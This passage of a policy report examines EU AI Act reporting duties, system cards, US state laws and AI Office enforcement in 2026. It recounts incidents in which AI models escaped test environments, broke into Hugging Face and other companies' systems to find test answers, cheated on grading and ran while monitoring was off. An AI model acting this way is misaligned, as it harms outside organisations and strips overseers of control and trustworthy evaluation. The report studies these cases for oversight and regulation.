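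Measure 7.5 requires companies to report such a change to the AI Office, and in this case the public learned of it too. Researchers elsewhere can now test their own models for the problem, which is a good argument for the broad reading of Measure 10.2.

### What outside evaluators add

Both companies' cards describe tests by outside evaluators. Anthropic's card covers work by METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's has sections on tests of GPT-6 Astra by the same institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Each company decides how much of an evaluator's work to include, so a report that the evaluator publishes itself is more informative.

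SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risk, published its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) on 2 December. SecureBio says OpenAI gave it several versions of the model, including one without any biological safeguards. It found no distinct jump in biological ability. But in a test that asks for help evading screening, an early version rarely refused when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that normally surround the model. Earlier models had refused more often in comparable tests. After SecureBio reported this weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

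Versions with all the safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would have been protected in this test even without the correction. But the model itself should also refuse, in case an attacker gets past the filters. SecureBio's account shows that an outside evaluator can change a model before release, which a table of final scores would not have shown.

It also shows how little time evaluators have. SecureBio received access on Monday 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on Friday 13 November. It had 15 weekdays in total, and had the updated release candidates for only six of them. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, though not as a fixed minimum, and an experienced team with its own tests may need less. But a team that has a release candidate for only six days can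 hardly design new tests for an unexpected result.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

System cards concentrate on safety. Stanford CRFM's *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, published in December 2025, covers a wider range of disclosures. Researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators concern how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release.

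| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| Amazon | 39 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Meta | 31 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| Mistral | 18 |
| Midjourney | 14 |
| xAI | 14 |

The average score is just under 41, but it falls to about 30 without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly serve businesses. The researchers suggest that the large American developers in the middle of the table score high enough to avoid embarrassment but have little reason to aim for the top.

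The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The researchers added indicators on topics such as data acquisition and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the drop does not prove that companies became more secretive by the same amount. Still, some companies' scores fell sharply. Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 under the same changes.

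Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. The EU's training summary has since made a little more information about training data public. Compute figures go to the AI Office rather than the public, and neither the summary nor the Model Documentation Form covers a model's effects on society. Of these three areas, a new edition would probably find improvement only in training data.

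The scores measure openness, so a company could earn a high one by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model. The index also counts every indicator equally, though a reader interested in systemic risk might give more weight to the results of a cyber evaluation than to a description of data labelling.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Sometimes a company discloses something that no rule requires and that changes how outsiders see the whole field. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over all steps, of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same result in a more intuitive form:

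perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 25% has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

Before the publication, outsiders mostly had to infer progress from benchmarks, which combine the effects of pretraining, later training and better tools. The record shows the effect of pretraining alone. Using OpenAI's data, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. To illustrate with invented figures, if the loss falls by 0.05 a year, perplexity falls by about 5% a year, and if the loss falls seven times as fast, by 0.35 a year, perplexity falls by about 30%.

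METR notes that standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. In a simple form of these laws, the part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks as a power of compute:

removable loss = A × compute^(−α)

Suppose α is 0.05, compute grows tenfold every year, and the removable loss starts at 1. Each year leaves 10^(−0.05), or about 89%, of the previous year's value:

| Year | Removable loss | Fall during the year |
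|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

The falls get smaller even though compute keeps growing at the same rate. This pattern implied that pretraining would deliver less each year. METR's calculation instead indicates a sharp acceleration, which is a reason to take more seriously the possibility that dangerous abilities will arrive earlier than the old trend implied. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

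The curve doesn't show whether OpenAI used far more compute, better data, a more efficient architecture or some combination of these. The cause matters because competitors with enough money could match a larger training run, whereas a new method might remain OpenAI's secret or spread quickly to developers with far less compute.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which outsiders can't use to repeat the test. A model trained on more code of a similar style could get better at predicting this code without improving as much on biology or law. The recent period covers less than a year, so a few unusually good models have a large effect on the rate.

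A fall in loss also does not translate directly into a level of danger. Two models with the same loss may differ greatly in how well they can break into a computer system, depending on their later training, tools and safeguards. For a risk assessment, the record is an early warning that a company should test sooner and more often, but it cannot replace the tests.

Measure 7.5 may have required OpenAI to tell the AI Office about the cause, but none of the reports the EU requires companies to publish would have contained this curve.

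### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states require companies to publish more safety information than the EU does. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes its main duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators.

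The law allows a developer to include this report in a system card. Large developers' system cards are therefore no longer purely voluntary in the United States, and Europeans can read them too. Unlike Measure 10.2, SB 53 doesn't let a company decide that a summary is unnecessary. It also applies to developers that have not signed the European Code, such as Meta. If a company redacts a document, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

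SB 53 covers a narrower range of risks, however. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists causes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The European Code also requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, which could damage an election without injuring anyone.

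The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two laws that follow:

| Law | In force | Published safety framework | Further duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes | Transparency report for each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Yes | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours |
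| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yes | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. That is a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law probably works mainly through publicity and the threat of repeated penalties. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover up to $300 million.

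Illinois has the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company followed its published framework, which readers have to take on trust. The auditor's independence will matter as much as its access, as with outside evaluators.

Annual audits may also come late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, ten weeks before version 5.2. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after eleven weeks. At that pace, a company would release four or five leading models between audits, and the auditor would examine most of them only after millions of people had used them. Such audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than to deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

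### Doubts about reliability

By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture deserves attention because few people knew better how the company turned its internal findings into public documents. It gives readers a reason to worry about whether staff have time to investigate a strange result before publication, and whether anyone can delay a release because of it, though it does not by itself show that a card contains false results. OpenAI's reply doesn't resolve that worry. The company could support its reply by publishing examples of releases it postponed, with the test results that led to each delay.

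According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the alignment section on 9 September, six days after publication, and removed a comparison chart that it thought might confuse readers. It also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected the results of a health evaluation that it had configured wrongly.

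OpenAI deserves credit for recording these changes openly. The health scores have little to do with systemic risk. The additions to the alignment section matter more, because many people will have formed their opinion of the model in the first days after its release, when the limits of the tests were less prominent in the card. Outsiders could not have discovered the configuration error from the published scores.

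SB 53 provides a partial remedy by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in a test would not normally break the law. It would be harder to prove that a company had created a misleading impression by selecting favourable results.

The European Code addresses culture more directly. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that employees use and managers act on. The Code also includes protection from retaliation for people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The AI Office could ask OpenAI for its survey results and records of how managers handled employees' warnings, and compare them with Robinson's account.

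## Serious incident reports, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Most of the reports that providers owe under the AI Act describe a model around the time of its release, but Article 55(1)(c) requires reports on serious incidents. Providers of systemic-risk models must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about these incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

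The Commission has explained the purpose of incident reports mainly for high-risk AI systems, which have their own rule in Article 73. The aims include early warning for the authorities and accountability for providers, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). Freshfields' *Commission launches consultation on serious AI incident reporting rules* (2025) also lists timely correction and public trust. The draft does not cover systemic-risk models, for which the Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

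### What counts as serious

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes one of these harms, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

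DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The word "indirectly" could extend the definition to a model that merely helped a criminal write the code for an attack on a power grid. The definition is limited by the word "serious", but the Act doesn't specify how much damage is enough.

A cyberattack is not on the list, so a break-in counts under the Act only if it leads to one of the four harms. However, Commitment 9 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights by an outsider or by the model itself.

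| Type of harm | Named in the Act's definition | Initial report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No | 5 days |
| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

The Code and the Act may conflict here. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a signatory could argue that a breach without any of the four harms is not a serious incident and never starts the five-day period. On that reading, the five-day rule would only shorten the deadline for breaches that also cause one of those harms, such as property damage. But the Code requires signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That favours the broader reading, in which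 a breach alone starts the five-day period, because cyber offence is one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

### From the first report to the last

A complete report has nine items. The initial report covers seven of them: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The other two are any related patterns, such as data on near misses, and an analysis of the root causes. The company reports what it knows so far and records any gaps.

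Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after that. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

Signatories must also look for incidents. Measure 9.1 requires them to review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report problems. They must record relevant information before an incident occurs, because logs may be overwritten or scattered by the time a company learns of it.

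Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this principle with the EU's rules on notifying data breaches, but thinks it is not yet clear whether it will hold in practice. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it in an investigation has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had left a test environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, which it described a week later as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. The models broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

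OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The dates of the intrusion come from Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, as reported in Saunders's *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident after an outage |
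| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and notifies Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

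According to Saunders, Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time the two companies spoke. Hugging Face therefore detected, stopped and announced the attack before OpenAI, the models' developer, knew it was responsible.

### What the EU knew and how it responded

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The article doesn't say when OpenAI reported it, so it leaves open whether OpenAI met the Code's deadline.

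Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a company blog post". He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports his criticism but includes no reply from the Commission or OpenAI.

The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, also wanted a faster response and described Europe's reaction as "silence", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). At the time, the Commission could not yet open a formal investigation or impose a fine.

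The Commission became more outspoken in September, when it warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, according to Euractiv. A second case had come to light, in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly taken control of a German website in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier: "we take the matter very seriously". Regnier added that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv, however, reports that OpenAI never filed one on the German website, so Regnier may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face.

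In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, separately from the broader round it had begun in August. Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests in Dublin and said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December.

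### Did the break-in meet the definition?

The first part of the definition is easy to satisfy. The Act refers to an incident involving an AI *system*, while Article 55 regulates *models*, but a model that can run code and use tools is a system in any ordinary sense. The Code avoids the difficulty because its test is whether the signatory's model was involved.

The harm is harder to classify. Nobody died, and OpenAI's account describes no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained access credentials and a limited amount of private data. This could be "serious harm to property" if data and control over a computer count as property, but the definition doesn't settle that. If the private data included personal information, the break-in might also have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.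 The definition doesn't require such an infringement to be serious.

The duty to report is much clearer under the Code, which OpenAI has signed. The break-in was a cyberattack, and OpenAI itself called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, could more easily argue that it didn't have to report the same event.

It is also unclear whether the harm must occur in Europe. Hugging Face is an American company, and the definition of a serious incident does not specify a location. But the duty exists to control systemic risk, which means a risk with a significant effect on the EU market. The Commission evidently considers location relevant, because in its October requests it asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc's summary of the Bloomberg report.

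Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

### One released model and one research model

The strongest argument against a duty to report is that the Act exempts testing before release, but the two models were probably in different legal positions.

OpenAI called only the research model "pre-release", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If so, the exemption no longer applied to Sol. The version in the test had weaker safeguards than the one customers used, but this makes little difference under the Code, because for risk assessment the term "model" includes versions of the most advanced models that have few or no safeguards.

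OpenAI attributes the main break-in to the research model. Sol repeated one of that model's attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. This smaller role may be enough, because the Code requires only that the model's involvement led to the breach "directly or indirectly". OpenAI could still argue that Sol's contribution was not serious on its own.

The research model is the harder case. The exemption seems to apply, because OpenAI was testing the model and never planned to sell it. But Commitment 9 requires reports on incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's recitals expressly include development before release. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so if the exemption applies, OpenAI might have broken a commitment, but not the law, by staying silent.

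The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI had planned a closed test, but its models attacked a real company. The Act's drafters had in mind trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and it is uncertain whether a closed test that unintentionally affects outside systems also counts as real-world testing.

OpenAI's duty to report may therefore have depended on whether Sol happened to be involved. If the research model had carried out the same attack without Sol, the harm to Hugging Face would have been almost identical, but OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it. The exemption is sensible for experiments that stay inside a laboratory, but the authorities need to know when an experiment harms someone outside, whether or not the developer ever meant to sell the model.

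### When the five days began

The Code counts from the moment the signatory becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model. There are three plausible dates:

| Start | Reason | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 21 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own agents | 24 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects them to Hugging Face | 25 July |

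The last date fits the wording best. On 16 July, OpenAI could have read that an unknown AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and Measure 9.1 requires signatories to follow such news. But OpenAI would not have learned from it that its own model carried out the attack. The alert on 19 July, which concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI, would have started the period only if OpenAI already suspected a link to the attack, since the Code treats a reasonable suspicion of a causal link like an established one.

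The warning signs in May and early July came before the attack, so they could not start the period for reporting it. They may still be evidence that OpenAI should have recognised its involvement sooner. Because the Code's deadline depends on what a company knows, a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report than one that detects problems quickly.

If 20 July is correct, OpenAI could have announced the incident on 21 July, reported it to the AI Office four days later and still complied with the Code. Benifei's complaint therefore doesn't prove a violation, but it points to a weakness in the rule, because nothing requires a company to tell the AI Office before or at the same time as the public.

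The five-day deadline exists only in the Code. For a provider that hasn't signed it, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days. California's deadline is longer than the Code's, but it is fixed at 15 days.

### What the reports would have contained

OpenAI's report to the AI Office is not public, but the company's public statements show what the report could have included. The first seven items in the table are based on what was known by 25 July, and the last two on OpenAI's August account.

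| Item | Possible content |
|---|---|
| 1. Dates | About 11 to 13 July |
| 2. Harm and victims | Hugging Face; unauthorised access to its systems and data |
| 3. Chain of events | Models left a test environment, reached the internet and searched for the test's answers |
| 4. Model | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
| 5. Evidence of involvement | OpenAI's activity logs and Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
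| 6. Response | Stricter controls on research systems; a joint investigation with Hugging Face |
| 7. Recommendations to authorities | Unknown; possibly a warning to developers running similar tests |
| 8. Root causes | Models that had learned to cheat and to persist with impossible tasks; monitoring that was not running |
| 9. Patterns | Unauthorised communication and internet access since May |

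A first update would have been due by 22 August, four weeks after a report on 25 July. It would have needed to extend the list of victims, because on 28 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

The final report's due date depends on when the incident counts as resolved. Under the Code, the company must first have taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risk. If OpenAI had done so by 26 August, its final report would have been due by 25 October, but it wrote that day that some of its research systems still needed upgrades before work could resume. The Code doesn't specify how complete the measures must be or who decides. A company could therefore postpone its final report for months by keeping the incident open, although it would have to add new findings to its updates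 every four weeks.

### What tests before release miss

A capability test is designed to measure whether a model can complete a task, so the score would have left out much of what happened here. According to OpenAI, most of the agents that took part had already got the correct answer by cheating, and its grading program did not check how they had found it. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the program would check, and this gained them nothing in the test.

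The investigation also pointed to unsolved tasks as a cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. In a Model Report, an unsolved task normally counts as evidence of limited ability, but here the unsolved tasks seem to have led the models to take greater risks. This is a reason to give models a safe way to stop and to monitor them most closely on the hardest problems.

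Incident reports can also show why safeguards failed. OpenAI had software to monitor the models' chain of thought but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident. In a later test, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A system card that reported only results with these protections in place would therefore contain very little information about the danger to the company's own research systems.

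Some of the failures were human. One team noticed the unauthorised internet access in May, but its observation did not reach the managers who handled the security incident on 5 July. Those managers repaired the affected system and let testing resume without understanding how far the models had gone. Model tests cannot detect this kind of communication failure between teams.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company has to report a near miss only if it can reasonably connect the near miss to a serious incident, and then only as part of the ninth item.

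Even this requirement may not apply to unreleased models. The ninth item covers patterns that a company finds through post-market monitoring, which by the glossary's definition starts when a model goes on the market. Read literally, the item excludes a warning sign in a research model, although a company could include that sign in its root cause analysis.

Some events fall between a near miss and a serious incident, as a case from May 2026 shows. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, and had allegedly tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the library to perform harmless tasks and retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempt. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, but that the AI Office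 knew of the case and was in contact with the company. Euractiv infers from this and the German website case that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report incidents narrowly.

Both events came about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. They may not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, especially if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right. But a short notice about each in May or June would have given the AI Office evidence, before the more serious break-in, that agents were acting outside their assigned tasks. In mid-September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster incident reporting. The AI Office could ask all signatories to report near misses quarterly, in less detail than serious incidents.

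### What stays confidential

Incident reports fall under the Act's confidentiality rules, and the Code's measure on public summaries does not mention them. The public knows much about the Hugging Face case because OpenAI chose to publish a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. Another company could send the AI Office all nine items without publishing anything.

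Other developers lose the most from this secrecy. Many of them run similar tests, and OpenAI expects models from other developers, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. A developer that learns that monitoring was switched off during a competitor's test can check its own settings the same day. Secrecy also prevents researchers from calculating how often incidents occur or whether they are becoming more frequent. It took a journalist's question for the public to learn that no report existed in the RubyGems case.

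There are good reasons to delay publication. A detailed report could help attackers before the affected companies have fixed their systems, and companies may admit mistakes more readily in private. Neither reason justifies keeping every incident secret permanently. The AI Office could publish the number of reports each year, by company and type of harm. It could also publish a short account of the causes once the security flaws are fixed. For near misses, it could leave out the company's name so that developers have less to fear from reporting them.

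## The AI Office's first requests for information, August 2026

Providers send the AI Office Model Reports and incident reports. Since 2 August 2026, the Office can also demand information. It first did so on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Its questions give some idea of what the Office still didn't know, or didn't trust, a year after the reporting duties began.

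### From a request to a fine

The Act gives the Office three powers over model providers, backed by fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as steps of increasing force.

Under Article 91, the Office can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation, its Model Reports and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Office must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

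Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. If a provider wrote that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks, the Office could use that access to send the model several thousand such requests and count the refusals.

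Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission and the provider may hold a "structured dialogue" first. If the provider then offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding of wrongdoing.

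Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider without first going through every other enforcement step. For example, the Commission doesn't have to evaluate a model before fining its provider for never publishing a training summary.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns.

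### What a "simple request" requires

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler considers misleading. The term is familiar from EU competition law, where a company may ignore a simple request but may not answer it falsely, and only a request by formal decision compels an answer. Article 91 of the AI Act, by contrast, obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for.

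Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one, after which the company risks a fine for not responding. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be punished for refusing even if it has met all its other duties.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, whether deliberately or carelessly. For example, if a provider replied that outside evaluators had "full access" to its model when they had only used the version that customers get, the Commission could fine it for the misleading answer, even if the Act had never required it to give the evaluators more access.

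### The fine for a provider with €20 billion in turnover

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine of €600 million is about eleven days of the provider's revenue. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum lags behind a fast-growing company's current turnover. If this provider's turnover rose to €50 billion in the year of the decision, €600 million would be only 1.2% of it.

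Sources disagree about the maximum fine for failing to answer a request or answering it falsely. Christoph puts it at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would be €200 million here. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, puts it at 3%. The blog is right, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for breaches of duty and for failed or false answers. The lower figures come from Article 99, which concerns false information given to national authorities. The maximum fine for misleading the AI Office about a safeguard is therefore the same as for not having the safeguard. The actual fine would depend on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

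### Who received the requests, and when

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had told Euractiv by 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. This fits Mätzler's date, which was a Monday. Some accounts date the first requests to 1 September, but that was the day the Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing, as TIC's en la Web explains.

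Accounts also differ on who received the requests. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, which cites the Italian news agency ANSA, describes a single group of over 30 companies that received questions about safety, copyright or both. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reports that the Office sent some developers of the "most advanced" models questions about safety and security, and separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's version is more reliable, and it agrees with Mätzler's account that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55.

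Virkkunen did not name any recipients. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say which companies had received requests. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

The Office sent the safety questions to only some leading developers, because it had already been in close dialogue with others. Receiving the questions is therefore not a sign of a violation, and a company that did not receive them may have answered earlier. The copyright requests are more informative about their recipients, because they went to developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored the Office's informal questions.

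### What the Office should already have known

The table compares the questions Virkkunen described with the reports a signatory of the Code should already have prepared. The question about containment comes from her October remarks, as Constantin reports them.

| Question | Where the answer should have been | What may have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| How does the company stop people or AI from stealing the model? | Security section of the Model Report | Evidence that the protection works |
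| Do models run in environments they cannot break out of? | Security section of the Model Report | Details of the systems used for research and testing |
| How much access do outside evaluators get? | Evaluators' reports and the description of their access | Access after release |
| What does the company do with outside safety advice? | Partly in the reasons for release | Advice it rejected, and why |
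| How does it monitor the use of a released model? | Description of safeguards; later updates | Results from actual use |
| How does it comply with copyright law? | Training summary; copyright policy | The policy itself |

On paper, the Office should have had at least part of the answer to every safety question. It might not have, for several innocent reasons: companies that haven't signed the Code don't write Model Reports, older models have until 2027 to comply, and the Commission had promised to be patient with signatories in the first year.

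The Office may also have wanted companies to repeat some answers in a form with more legal force. The Model Report comes from a voluntary code, so to fine a company for a misleading passage in it, the Commission would probably have to show that the company also breached Article 55. If the company repeats the passage in reply to a formal request, the misleading reply is itself grounds for a fine.

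The question about outside advice addresses a gap in the reports. A signatory must state whether evaluators influenced its decision to release a model, but the Code does not require it to list their recommendations and say how it responded to each. If OpenAI had ignored SecureBio's warning about GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, the Office might have learned of it only from SecureBio's own report, if at all.

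A company writes the Model Report before it has seen how the public uses the model, so the report can describe the monitoring system but not its findings. Those can only come in later updates, which are due every six months. For a model released in March 2026, the Office might not have received an update by the time it sent its questions.

The copyright requests concerned policies that Article 53 requires providers to have but not to publish or send to anyone, so a formal request is the surest way for the Office to see one. By contrast, anyone could already tell when a company had not published a training summary.

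### What followed by December

The number of published training summaries roughly doubled between early August and early December, probably in part because of the requests. Some of the increase also comes from new models and from companies that were already preparing summaries. The Commission does not appear to have published any results from the copyright requests.

On safety, the Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about particular incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

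Those questions also overlap with the standing reports, since changes to risk assessment belong in the updated Framework and new safeguards in the updated Model Report. The Office can learn more by asking for the number of incidents, because companies only have to report those they consider serious. Comparing that number with the reports filed can show how many incidents a company decided not to report.

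Coverage of these requests does not mention Google, although the company disclosed a security incident of its own on 18 September. During a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this as similar to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google may have satisfied the Office voluntarily, or the Office may have sent it an unreported request.

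By early December, four months after gaining its powers, the Office had not gone beyond requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic under Article 91, according to Stanciuc, although formal proceedings may be close.

### Can the Office check what companies tell it?

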